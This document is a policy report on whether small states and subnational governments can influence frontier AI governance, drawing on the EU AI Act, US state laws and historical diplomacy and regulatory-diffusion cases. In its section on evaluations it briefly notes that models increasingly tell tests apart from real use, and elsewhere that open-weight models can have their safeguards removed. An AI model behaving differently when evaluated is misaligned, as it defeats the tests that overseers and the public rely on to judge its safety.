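# Can small states and subnational governments shape the governance of frontier AI?

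## Frontier AI and what smaller governments could change

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise a contract, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A few companies in the United States and China, called frontier developers, train these models, and people in nearly every country use them. Most of those people live under governments that have no frontier developer on their territory. Others live in places like California, which has several but whose national government can overrule it. Law and bargaining power both affect whether either kind of government can change the safety rules and practices that frontier developers follow.

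Laws usually define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes serious risk from 10^25. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability alone. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but it becomes outdated and depends on companies disclosing how they train their models. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS reported only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. That count is probably low, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose much about how they train their largest systems.

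### Who builds the models, and why training decisions travel

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. Companies produced more than 90% of the world total. Frontier models are a narrower class than notable ones, and their development is more concentrated. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no developer outside the two leading countries that had crossed California's threshold by July 2026, going by public estimates. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models below it. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is Californian, and Schwab and colleagues class Britain as hosting no frontier developer.

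Cost explains much of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Developers build a model in stages. They first collect text, images and code, and filter out what they do not want the model to learn. In pre-training, they run the model over that data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, until it has learned general patterns of language and fact. In post-training, they reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they do not. They then build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and further filters, and release it.

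Decisions made at each stage carry over to later users. For example, filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but a customer who receives the finished model cannot filter that data. Schwab and colleagues also cite sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, but people can produce it wherever the model is available.

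Training does not fully determine how a model behaves. A hospital in Oslo or a bank in Lagos can give the model its own instructions, add a filter or train it further on local data. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, users can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. But a flaw in a model that underlies hundreds of products can appear in all of them at once, in every country where people use them.

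Governments can therefore regulate both the use of AI and its development. Any government can regulate the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI in its territory. Governments can also regulate how developers train, test and release models, but for most governments those developers are in another jurisdiction. The dispute over smaller governments is mainly about regulating developers.

### Four kinds of government

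California is a subnational host, meaning a government below the national level with frontier developers in its territory. It can legislate for companies that operate there, take them to court through its attorney general, protect employees who report dangers and set terms for what state agencies buy. Its AI industry would also be expensive to move. The Next Web (2026) put private AI investment in California at $218 billion in 2025, more than three quarters of the US total. However, California cannot sign treaties or control exports, and Congress can override its laws through preemption.

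Illinois has the same powers on paper but no major developer. Its leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic comes from their sales to people in Illinois. Under the frontier law it adopted in July 2026, its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. The law's supporters put more weight on the states' combined share of the market. Lawmakers, who had an interest in a large figure, estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

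A small state is a sovereign country, such as Singapore or Iceland, whose market and power are too small to compel a frontier developer alone. Unlike California, small states have the legal power to sign treaties, vote at the United Nations and decide on what terms a product enters the country, and no national legislature stands above their own. (Iceland takes over much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area, without a vote on it.) But they have few customers. Singapore and Switzerland lead the world in AI authors and inventors relative to population, with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants by Stanford HAI's count, but Singapore has only about six million people, so its total is fewer than 7,000.

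Canada is a middle power, meaning a country with regional or international influence that is neither the United States nor China and hosts no frontier developer. It belongs to the G7, has a market several times the size of Singapore's, and has a domestic AI company, Cohere. Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and by November 2026 campaigners were urging EU leaders to back it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

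Many writers use "middle power" more loosely. Schwab and colleagues count Singapore as one, as does *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The report describes the whole group as structurally constrained and inclined towards soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary codes without penalties. The distinction between middle powers and small states still matters, because a company would lose far less by leaving a market of six million people than one of forty million. Schwab and colleagues also write that these countries face companies they "cannot license or tax". This is slightly overstated, because a country can attach conditions to sales on its own territory, even though it cannot regulate a training run abroad.

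### The instruments in use

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what it does about them and how it secures its models. Many of the commitments are conditional. For example, a company may commit to adding certain safeguards before release if a test shows that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. CSIS compared nine texts (six US state bills, the EU's code for AI models, the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic) and found four requirements in all of them: developers must have a framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and reduce those risks.

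Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Some are fixed sets of questions. In others, which developers call red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Good behaviour in either kind of test does not reliably predict good behaviour in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Developers send incident reports to a public authority after something has gone wrong. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The EU's code sets more deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property. Incident reporting is less established elsewhere. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

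In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety practices. What the audit can show depends on what the auditor has to check. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company can pass such an audit with a model that is still too risky to release.

The European Union fits none of the four kinds of government, but its AI Act is the strongest attempt so far to regulate frontier developers from outside their home countries. Most of the Act deals with uses of AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. A separate part requires every provider of a general-purpose model to supply technical documentation and have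 a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the Commission's AI Office designates, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack.

The Act states those duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show it another way. The Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

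The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people for a market of some 450 million, according to Stan in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Illinois or Iceland would struggle to assemble even a team of that size.

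### What counts as shaping

"Influence" can mean anything from a seat at a conference to a cancelled product launch, so it helps to divide it into four levels.

1. **Being consulted.** Officials or experts from a smaller country comment on a draft or join a panel. Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, for instance, contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Nothing need change as a result.
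2. **Having a text copied.** Another government takes over the wording or the design of a rule, as Illinois did with the laws of California and New York.
3. **Changing a larger jurisdiction's law.** A national government or the EU adopts a rule that it would not otherwise have adopted. CSIS sees the state bills as an inspiration for a possible federal law in the United States. That would reach this rung only if Congress passed it.
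4. **Changing what a developer does.** A company runs a test that it would have skipped, delays a release or guards its models better.

Only the fourth rung reduces risk directly, and the other three matter mostly as ways of reaching it. A government can skip rungs, since a law can change a company's conduct without anyone copying it. Changes on the fourth rung also vary a lot in size. For example, a longer compliance document is a smaller change than a different decision about training.

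A claim that a smaller government influenced frontier AI governance depends on what would have happened without its action. The order of events is not enough to establish this, because two similar laws may both come from the same source without either having caused the other. CSIS attributes the similarity between American state laws and the EU's code to what it calls coevolution, in which the same people and companies worked on all of them at about the same time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported an early California bill, and soon after the governor vetoed it, he began chairing a working group on the EU code. Most of the state bills take their compute threshold from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

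The same caution applies to companies. Developers had promised safety frameworks at Seoul in May 2024, before any US state required one. A law that makes frameworks compulsory therefore has an effect only if it leads a company without a framework to adopt one, penalizes companies for breaking theirs, or preserves practices that competition would otherwise have eroded. Preserving those practices may be the most valuable effect, but it is the hardest to observe because the decline never happens. Comparisons provide better evidence. The law probably contributed if a company changes only the practices it covers, or if rivals outside its scope do not change at all.

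### Five channels and the case against

The proposals for smaller governments fall into five groups.

- Through legislation, a host or a sizeable market can impose a duty that other governments copy, or that developers follow everywhere because separate versions would cost more.
- Through technical standards, experts from a country of any size can help to write the detailed methods that laws and contracts later rely on.
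- Through research, testing institutes and hosted talks, a small government can supply evidence, skilled staff or neutral ground that larger governments and developers need.
- Through purchasing, investment and control of inputs, a government can make safety a condition of its money, or of things that developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.
- Through coalitions, several governments can pool their markets, staff and votes, so that a developer or a great power faces one demand from all of them.

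All five face an objection from critics such as the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues that domestic rules in these countries never constrained frontier development much and are now counterproductive. He thinks their governments would do better to govern how people use AI at home.

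## What diplomacy by regions and small states has achieved

Regions and small states were trying to change the behaviour of larger powers on trade, climate, disarmament and war crimes long before frontier AI existed, usually without a large market. The four levels of influence (being consulted, having a text copied, changing a larger jurisdiction's law, changing conduct) also apply to these older cases, where "conduct" means that of the companies or great powers a government hoped to influence.

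### How scholars study the foreign relations of regions

Paradiplomacy means the foreign relations that subnational governments conduct on their own behalf. Kamiński's *Paradiplomacy* traces the word to the historian Rohan Butler in 1961, but it entered mainstream research through a 1984 article by the political scientist Ivo Duchacek. Duchacek used it as shorthand for "parallel diplomacy", in which a region deals directly with foreign actors and may support, correct, duplicate or challenge its own country's diplomacy. Most paradiplomacy concerns what diplomats call low policy, such as investment, culture and the environment, because regions control those subjects at home.

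Duchacek, Panayotis Soldatos and other early scholars studied federations such as Canada and the United States, and looked for the origins of paradiplomacy in domestic changes that pushed regions to act abroad. Soldatos also described four patterns of relations between regions and central governments. A central government can coordinate a region's activity abroad, include it in national foreign policy, let it run in parallel without conflict, or face opposition from it. The same region can move from one pattern to another. In October 2022, the US State Department set up a unit to work with mayors and governors. *Diplomacy in Crisis, Subnational Diplomacy Evolves* (Jordan and Klaus, 2025) describes American cities that kept up their ties with China more quietly because national politics had turned against them.

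The most complete framework comes from Kuznetsov (2011), in *Subnational governments in international affairs*, a dissertation that tested it on the Canadian province of Alberta and later became a book. Kuznetsov asks six questions about any region:

- What caused its foreign activity to grow? There are eleven candidates, among them globalisation, decentralisation, borders and ambitious regional leaders, and the researcher rates each as strong, moderate, weak or absent.
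- What does national law allow, especially on making treaties?
- Is the main motive economic, political, cultural or the management of a shared border?
- By what means does the region act: a foreign affairs department, offices abroad, official visits, trade fairs, networks of regions or a place in national delegations?
- How does the central government respond?
- What are the consequences for the whole nation?

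The last question has three possible answers in the framework: national foreign policy may become more efficient, because regions take over what they do best; it may become more democratic; or the country may start to break up. All three are effects on the region's own country, not on the foreign government or company the region was dealing with. A region could therefore score highly on causes, means and consequences without having influenced anyone abroad.

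Later quantitative work also deals mostly with activity. *Bringing Capacity Back In* (Kovacikova, 2025) compared 517 subnational governments in the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and found that revenue, skilled staff and access to information predicted which of them opened offices abroad. Forty US states had an overseas office in 2002 (Cassey, 2009, *The Location of U.S. States' Overseas Office*), and governors led more than 500 trade missions between 1997 and 2006.

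Effects are harder to measure. Governors do not choose destinations at random, as Cassey (2010) confirmed in *State Trade Missions*. They may well visit places where trade is already growing, so a simple comparison would credit the visit with growth that would have happened anyway. California's closure of all 12 of its overseas offices on 1 January 2004 offered a way around this problem, because the state closed them over a budget crisis, for reasons unrelated to trade. In *California's Exports and the 2004 Overseas Office Closures*, Cassey (2008) followed exports to 44 countries over eight years and compared destinations that had lost an office with those that never had one. Exports would have been an estimated 0.02% higher with the offices open, and even that estimate was not robust.

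*Measuring the impact of regional export promotion* (Gil-Pareja, Llorca and Martínez Serrano, 2008) found, by contrast, that the trade agencies of Spanish regions raised exports, apparently by more than Spain's embassies and consulates did, though the effect varied by region. The Californian result deserves somewhat more weight, because the Spanish estimate comes from a statistical model of trade flows, without a sudden closure to test it. Export promotion is also an easy test of regional diplomacy, because the foreign buyer gains from the deal, whereas a new safety duty burdens the developer that accepts it.

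Klaus and Polsky (2023) judged in *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* that a decade of growth in subnational diplomacy had not extended to AI. City and state officials took guidance from national and international frameworks but did "not yet have influence" on them. Three US states have passed frontier AI laws since then, so the finding is out of date for legislation. For diplomacy, individual cases in other fields are better evidence.

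### Three regions

**Massachusetts and Burma.** In June 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. The state kept a list of such companies, but a listed company could still win a contract if it underbid its rivals by more than 10%. The law exempted news reporting, medical supplies and international telecommunications. In the state senate's debate that March, Senator Lees objected that "we should not be setting foreign policy", and Senator Walsh replied that the federal government got many of its best ideas from Massachusetts (legislative records posted by Boston University, 2023).

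A few companies did leave. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, as *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the record showed that 34 members of the council, a business association, had been on the state's list in 1998, and that three members had withdrawn from Burma since the law passed. Cultural Survival's *Free Burma Movement Regains Momentum after Court Decision*, an account sympathetic to the campaign, names five companies that had left by the end of 1996, including Apple and Hewlett-Packard. The law was only one of the pressures on them, since campaigners were also organising boycotts and shareholder votes, and at least nineteen municipal governments had similar purchasing rules. Massachusetts probably reached the fourth level with a handful of companies, but most of those on the list did not leave.

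Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma, though the timing does not prove that the state law led to them. The federal sanctions were narrower. They allowed the president to ban new investment by Americans, whereas Massachusetts also penalised foreign companies and existing operations. The European Union and Japan then lodged complaints against the United States at the World Trade Organization over the Massachusetts law. American diplomats reported that their meetings with EU officials about Burma were often taken up by discussion of that law.

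The trade council sued in April 1998, and a district court barred the state from enforcing its law that year. In June 2000 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal law displaced it. The justices found three conflicts. The state's sanctions had no end date, so the president could not suspend them as a reward for progress. They also covered companies and contracts that Congress had chosen to exempt. Finally, they made it harder for the president to build a common strategy with other countries, as Congress had instructed. The court reached this result even though the state and Congress shared a goal. Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, stressed that the ruling was narrow, because Congress could have reversed it by approving such laws and the justices did not decide whether the state sanctions against South Africa in the 1980s had been valid. Burma's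 generals ruled directly until 2011.

**The carbon market of California and Quebec.** California and Quebec each regulated companies at home and then linked their systems. Under cap and trade, a government limits emissions, issues allowances up to that limit and lets companies trade them. California's legislature authorised its programme in 2006, trading rules took effect in 2013 and the link with Quebec began in 2014, according to a court brief for former US diplomats published by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Californian refinery can now cover its emissions with Quebec allowances, and vice versa.

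The Trump administration sued in 2019 over the link between California's cap-and-trade programme and Quebec's. Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Dismisses Federal Challenge to California’s Cap-and-Trade Linkage to Quebec Program* lists four constitutional grounds for the suit. In March 2020 Judge William Shubb rejected two of them, ruling that the link was neither a forbidden treaty nor an unapproved compact with a foreign power. The last claim he ruled on was that California had intruded on foreign affairs. Federal lawyers argued that the state had no right to an independent foreign policy on greenhouse gases and was obstructing both the 1992 UN climate convention and the president's plan to leave the Paris Agreement, according to Legal Planet's *Trump Administration's Court Challenge to California-Quebec Cap-and-Trade Agreement Again Rejected* (2020). Shubb ruled for California again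 on 17 July, writing that the government had not identified "a clear and express foreign policy" in direct conflict with the programme, Courthouse News reported. Former diplomats had told the court that the link would not get in the way of American negotiators.

A lawyer writing on JD Supra thought that Shubb was right but was not confident that the Supreme Court would agree. The Court never had to decide, because the Biden administration dropped the appeal. Still, the difference from the Massachusetts case is fairly clear, because Congress had passed a law about Burma but not about linked carbon markets, and California was regulating emissions on its own territory.

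The market reached the fourth level, since power stations and refineries in both places must hold allowances. The size of its effect is less certain. The price stayed close to the legal minimum for most of the first eight years, which suggests that the cap required little beyond what other rules and the economy were already achieving. The link also depends on each government's willingness to stay in it. Ontario joined in January 2018, and a newly elected premier withdrew it that July. The evidence for wider influence is weaker still. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Affirming Subnational Diplomacy via Paris* credits California with changing the behaviour of its followers abroad, but offers no measurement. The United States still left the Paris Agreement in 2020, and Congress has never adopted a national carbon market.

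**Wallonia and the trade agreement with Canada.** Wallonia, the French-speaking south of Belgium, had about 3.6 million people in 2016, less than 1% of the EU's population. The EU wanted to sign a trade agreement with Canada known as CETA, and all EU member states had to consent. Under Belgium's constitution, the federal government could not sign without the consent of its regions. On 14 October 2016 the Walloon parliament refused. Its main objections were to competition for farmers and to a special court in which foreign investors could sue governments. Wallonia held up the agreement, which covered more than 500 million people, for two weeks. The Belgian governments resolved their dispute on 27 October, the day the EU and Canada had planned to sign, and the EU and Canada signed three days later.

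Wallonia won declarations on how the parties would interpret CETA, safeguards for farmers and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court whether the investor court was lawful. The treaty's text did not change, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that the investor court was lawful. Most of CETA has applied since September 2017, but the investor court cannot start work until every member state has ratified the treaty, and ten of the 27 had not done so by the end of 2024. Pressure for that delay also came from other governments and a German constitutional case, so Wallonia was only partly responsible for it.

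The result belongs at the third level because it slightly changed a larger jurisdiction's commitments. It did not give regions lasting power over trade policy. After a 2017 court opinion clarified which powers belonged to the EU alone, the Commission began to separate investment from trade. The trade agreements with Japan and Singapore then took effect without a vote in any regional parliament.

### Four initiatives by small states

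**Malta and the seabed.** In August 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly to put the seabed on its agenda, as any member state can. Malta had been independent for three years and had roughly 300,000 people. On 1 November, Pardo spoke for about three hours on the geology, law and military uses of the deep ocean floor. He warned that countries with the right technology would soon divide the ocean floor among themselves, and proposed treating it as the "common heritage of mankind", under an international agency.

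The Assembly set up a committee within weeks, endorsed the principle in 1970 with no votes against, and opened a treaty conference in 1973. Pardo's phrase is in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which most countries have joined. The convention also created the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, which licenses companies and governments to explore for minerals.

But the same conference gave coastal states control of resources out to 200 nautical miles, which took much of the valuable seabed out of the common area. Pardo was openly disappointed. The United States refused to sign the convention, mainly because of the mining rules. In 1994 industrial countries secured a rewrite that dropped compulsory transfers of technology, but the US Senate still did not ratify the convention. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters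 under American law. Malta's initiative changed the law for most of the world, but so far it has not bound the United States, the country most able to ignore it.

**Trinidad and Tobago and the International Criminal Court.** UN lawyers drafted statutes for a world criminal court in the early 1950s, but the General Assembly shelved them during the cold war. In 1989 A. N. R. Robinson, prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, revived the idea. He wanted a court that could try international drug traffickers, who were too powerful for the courts of small Caribbean states. The Assembly passed the question to its International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, which produced a draft statute in 1994. At a conference in Rome in 1998, 120 states voted for the court and seven voted against. The court opened in 2002.

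Trinidad and Tobago probably brought the court forward by some years. The wars in Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda led the Security Council to create two temporary tribunals in 1993 and 1994, which would have revived interest in a permanent court even without Robinson, but the Commission was already at work when the crises came. The states at Rome left out drug trafficking, so Trinidad and Tobago did not get the court it had asked for. The United States, China and Russia are not members. In the court's first two decades, all the people it convicted of war crimes and crimes against humanity were members of African armed groups, and it had little visible effect on the great powers' own forces.

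**The island states and 1.5 °C.** Low-lying islands formed the Alliance of Small Island States in 1990, and from about 2008 the alliance argued that the accepted limit of 2 °C of warming would put some of its members under water. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009 it asked for a limit of 1.5 °C, but the larger powers wrote 2 °C into the summit's accord and promised only to consider the lower figure later. The islands used that promise to keep pressing for 1.5 °C, and in 2015 a formal review by scientists and officials reported that 2 °C was not a safe limit.

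At the Paris summit that December, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together the High Ambition Coalition. The European Union belonged to it from the start, and the United States and Brazil joined during the talks. The final agreement commits its parties to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. In return, the islands gave up the liability and compensation for climate damage that they had long sought, because the United States insisted on a clause ruling them out.

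The Paris conference also asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on 1.5 °C. The 2018 report found that meeting that goal would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050. Many governments and companies then adopted that date, so the islands' figure ended up in national laws, at the third level. Conduct has changed less. Global emissions kept rising after 2015, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times.

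**The nuclear ban treaty.** Between 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. Supporters of a ban then went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The UN's usual body for disarmament treaties works by consensus, so any nuclear-armed state could have blocked them there. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the negotiations, and in July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021.

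No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. Nor have the countries that rely on American nuclear protection, such as Japan and the members of NATO. Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful and persuading banks not to finance them. That may yet happen, but the nuclear-armed states have kept modernising their arsenals. The supporters got a treaty by choosing a forum where the states whose behaviour they wanted to change did not have to agree to it.

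### Which conditions recur

These seven initiatives are a biased sample because all are well known and six left a law, a court or a treaty in force. The General Assembly's agenda runs to more than 150 items a year, and most proposals from small states leave no institution behind. Few scholars write about trade missions that produced nothing. Famous cases can suggest which conditions help, but they cannot show how often attempts under those conditions succeed. Looking at failures under the same conditions gives some protection against reading too much into the famous cases.

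Legal authority mattered most for the regions. Wallonia could refuse because Belgium's constitution gave it that power, and the two American cases depended on whether federal law or policy already stood in the way. Whether Congress will displace state AI laws is a separate question. Yet authority achieved little by itself. Ontario had the same powers as Quebec but left the carbon market within seven months, and the nuclear ban had little effect even though its supporters were sovereign states with every right to make a treaty.

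A veto is the strongest of these tools, but it works only while others need the holder's signature. At the Cancún climate talks in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final package in a forum that required consensus. The Mexican chair ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and declared the package adopted. The EU likewise responded to Wallonia's veto by trying to avoid the need for regional approval in later trade agreements. Frontier developers need no foreign region's signature to train a model, so nothing quite like the Walloon veto exists for AI development. A place on the agenda is far easier to get than a veto, but it gives much less influence.

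Very small governments can get expertise from outsiders. Robinson worked with Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, and the island states relied on outside lawyers and climate scientists. This fits Kovacikova's finding that staff and information predict which regions are active abroad. But the islands also had expert advice at Copenhagen, and they lost there. By 2015 they had a stronger scientific case and the support of the European Union and the United States.

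The attitude of the great powers explains more of these outcomes than any other factor here. Malta succeeded in 1967 partly because nobody could yet mine the deep seabed at a profit. In 1983 Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda with much the same argument about common heritage. They had many votes, but a group of states that included the United States and the Soviet Union already governed Antarctica by treaty and intended to keep doing so. The treaty's members soon stopped taking part in the votes, the treaty survived, and Malaysia joined it in 2011.

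Division among the great powers can help or hurt small states. It helped at the Paris climate talks, where the Europeans and Americans wanted partners against more reluctant countries and were willing to adopt the island states' temperature limit. In the 1950s it blocked the first plans for an international criminal court, which needed support from both sides of the cold war. The United States and China both care about frontier AI, so a small state hoping to repeat Malta's success is probably too late on the large questions, such as who may build the most capable models. It has a better chance on narrower questions where neither power has settled its position, or where one of them is looking for allies.

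## How one jurisdiction's rules have spread to others

A government that cannot persuade a larger power to sign a treaty can still pass a law at home, and other governments may copy it. Political scientists call this regulatory diffusion. Companies can also spread a rule by following it in places where no law requires them to. A small market is a much greater handicap when a rule spreads through companies than when it spreads through other governments.

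### Why governments copy one another

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four ways policies spread between governments. In learning, officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded. In competition, they consider whether customers or businesses would leave for a neighbour with a different rule. In imitation, they copy a place they would like to resemble, regardless of the policy's effects there. In coercion, a more powerful government pays for, requires or forbids the policy.

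Learning, competition and imitation are hard to tell apart, because each can produce the same pattern, in which one place passes a law and its neighbours follow. Neighbours may also act independently because they face the same problem. To separate the mechanisms, Shipan and Volden studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000, with a different measure for each one:

- For learning, they used the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the restriction.
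- For competition, they compared a city's population with that of neighbours within ten miles that had no restriction, since a smoker can drive to a restaurant in the next town.
- For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city in the state had already acted.
- For coercion, they recorded whether the state had its own law and whether state law barred cities from acting.

When Shipan and Volden tested each of the four mechanisms separately, all of them mattered. A city's odds of acting were 49% higher when the share of people covered elsewhere in the state rose by ten percentage points, and 14% lower when the city had three neighbours of equal size without a restriction. A state law that barred local rules cut the odds by 94%. Imitation at first appeared to roughly triple the odds, but its estimated effect fell by more than half once they included the other mechanisms, so much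 of what had looked like imitation was probably learning.

Timing helped to confirm this. A city that wants to resemble its larger neighbour can be expected to act quickly or not at all, whereas evidence about a policy stays useful for years. When Shipan and Volden looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, the effect of imitation fell by nearly half, but the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more from others, imitated less and worried less about losing customers, but state governments could coerce large and small cities alike.

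The measure of learning is the weakest part of the study, because it captures the opportunity to learn, not whether any official looked at results. More direct evidence may be available for a single law. If a government waited for results and its officials cited them, learning is the more likely explanation. Copied wording shows that governments were in contact, but not why one copied the other. Competition should weaken with distance, and a government that was coerced may drop the policy once the pressure ends.

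Laws can also spread from lower levels of government to higher ones. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether local smoking laws built momentum for state laws or reduced the demand for them. They found that states with more professional legislatures were better able to learn from their cities. This suggests that a state's frontier AI law is more likely to influence a national legislature that has the staff to study it.

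### When companies spread a rule themselves

The political scientist David Vogel described the California effect in 1995, naming it after the state's strict car standards. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, explain how it works through trade. When a large, rich market shuts out goods that do not meet a strict product standard, foreign companies redesign their goods to keep selling there. Making one version for every market is often cheaper, so they sell the stricter version at home too. They may then lobby their own government to adopt the standard, because it would raise costs for domestic rivals that have not yet switched.

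German carmakers broadly supported stricter European emission standards in the 1980s. They already built cars to American standards for export, so meeting stricter rules in Europe would cost them less than it would cost their competitors. Public concern about acid rain had already led the German government to support tighter rules, and the carmakers' position strengthened that support.

Statistical evidence for the California effect is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries tended to have stricter car standards if they exported more cars and parts to countries with strict standards, or if their car industries had more foreign investment. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what US states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The two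 results are compatible because an exported car has to meet the importing country's emission standard wherever it was made, while a factory's spending on its own pollution does not affect whether the car can be sold. The California effect is therefore probably strongest for rules about products.

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) explains how European Union rules spread. In the simplest form of the effect, a company follows an EU rule worldwide even though no other government has adopted it. Bradford sets five conditions for the effect and argued in 2012 that only the EU could exert this kind of influence across many areas of law.

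| Condition | Why it matters | Can a small state meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving must cost the company more than obeying | No |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials must be able to write the rule, detect violations and punish them | Often not in technical fields, though it can hire outside experts |
| Strict rules | A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the weaker ones too | Yes, by passing a law |
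| Targets that cannot move | Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave | Yes for consumers, but it has few of them |
| Non-divisibility | The company must find it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different markets | This depends on the product and the company, not on the state |

Non-divisibility can have legal, technical or economic causes. A merger is a legal example, because two global companies cannot merge in one place and stay separate in another. In 2001 the European Commission stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although American regulators had cleared the deal. The cause is economic when a company could make a separate version for each market, but that would cost more than following the strictest rule everywhere.

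A company's response to a new rule depends heavily on the size of the market that adopts it. The company can make a special version for that market, apply the rule worldwide, or leave. It will apply the rule worldwide only if that costs less than making a special version and less than the profit it would lose by leaving. Suppose that applying the rule worldwide costs $30 million and a special version costs $50 million. The company will follow the rule everywhere to keep a market worth $200 million in profit, but it will leave a market worth $10 million.

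Non-divisibility can therefore hurt a small state. If a local version cost only $5 million, the company would stay in the smaller market and obey the rule there. If applying the rule worldwide cost only $2 million, the company would do that for the smaller market too. A small state can thus change a company's conduct worldwide only with a rule that is cheap to follow, unless other governments adopt the rule as well. (How divisible compliance is for frontier models is a separate question.)

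### California's vehicle emission standards

California passed a law in 1959 that led to the country's first vehicle emission standards in the 1960s. The first federal standards were largely borrowed from California's. Carmakers feared that every state would write its own rules, so in 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. It made an exception for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, which meant California alone.

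California still needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can enforce a new standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the agency must grant the waiver unless California was arbitrary in finding its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards conflict with the act's requirements for vehicle standards. California has submitted more than 100 requests since 1967. The EPA rejected only one outright, in 2008, and withdrew one waiver in 2019 but restored it in 2022.

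In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's vehicle emission standards, provided that their rules are identical to California's and carmakers get two years' notice. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of standards, the federal one and California's. By May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in the United States. California's own market is large, but much of its influence over carmakers came from the other states that adopted its standards.

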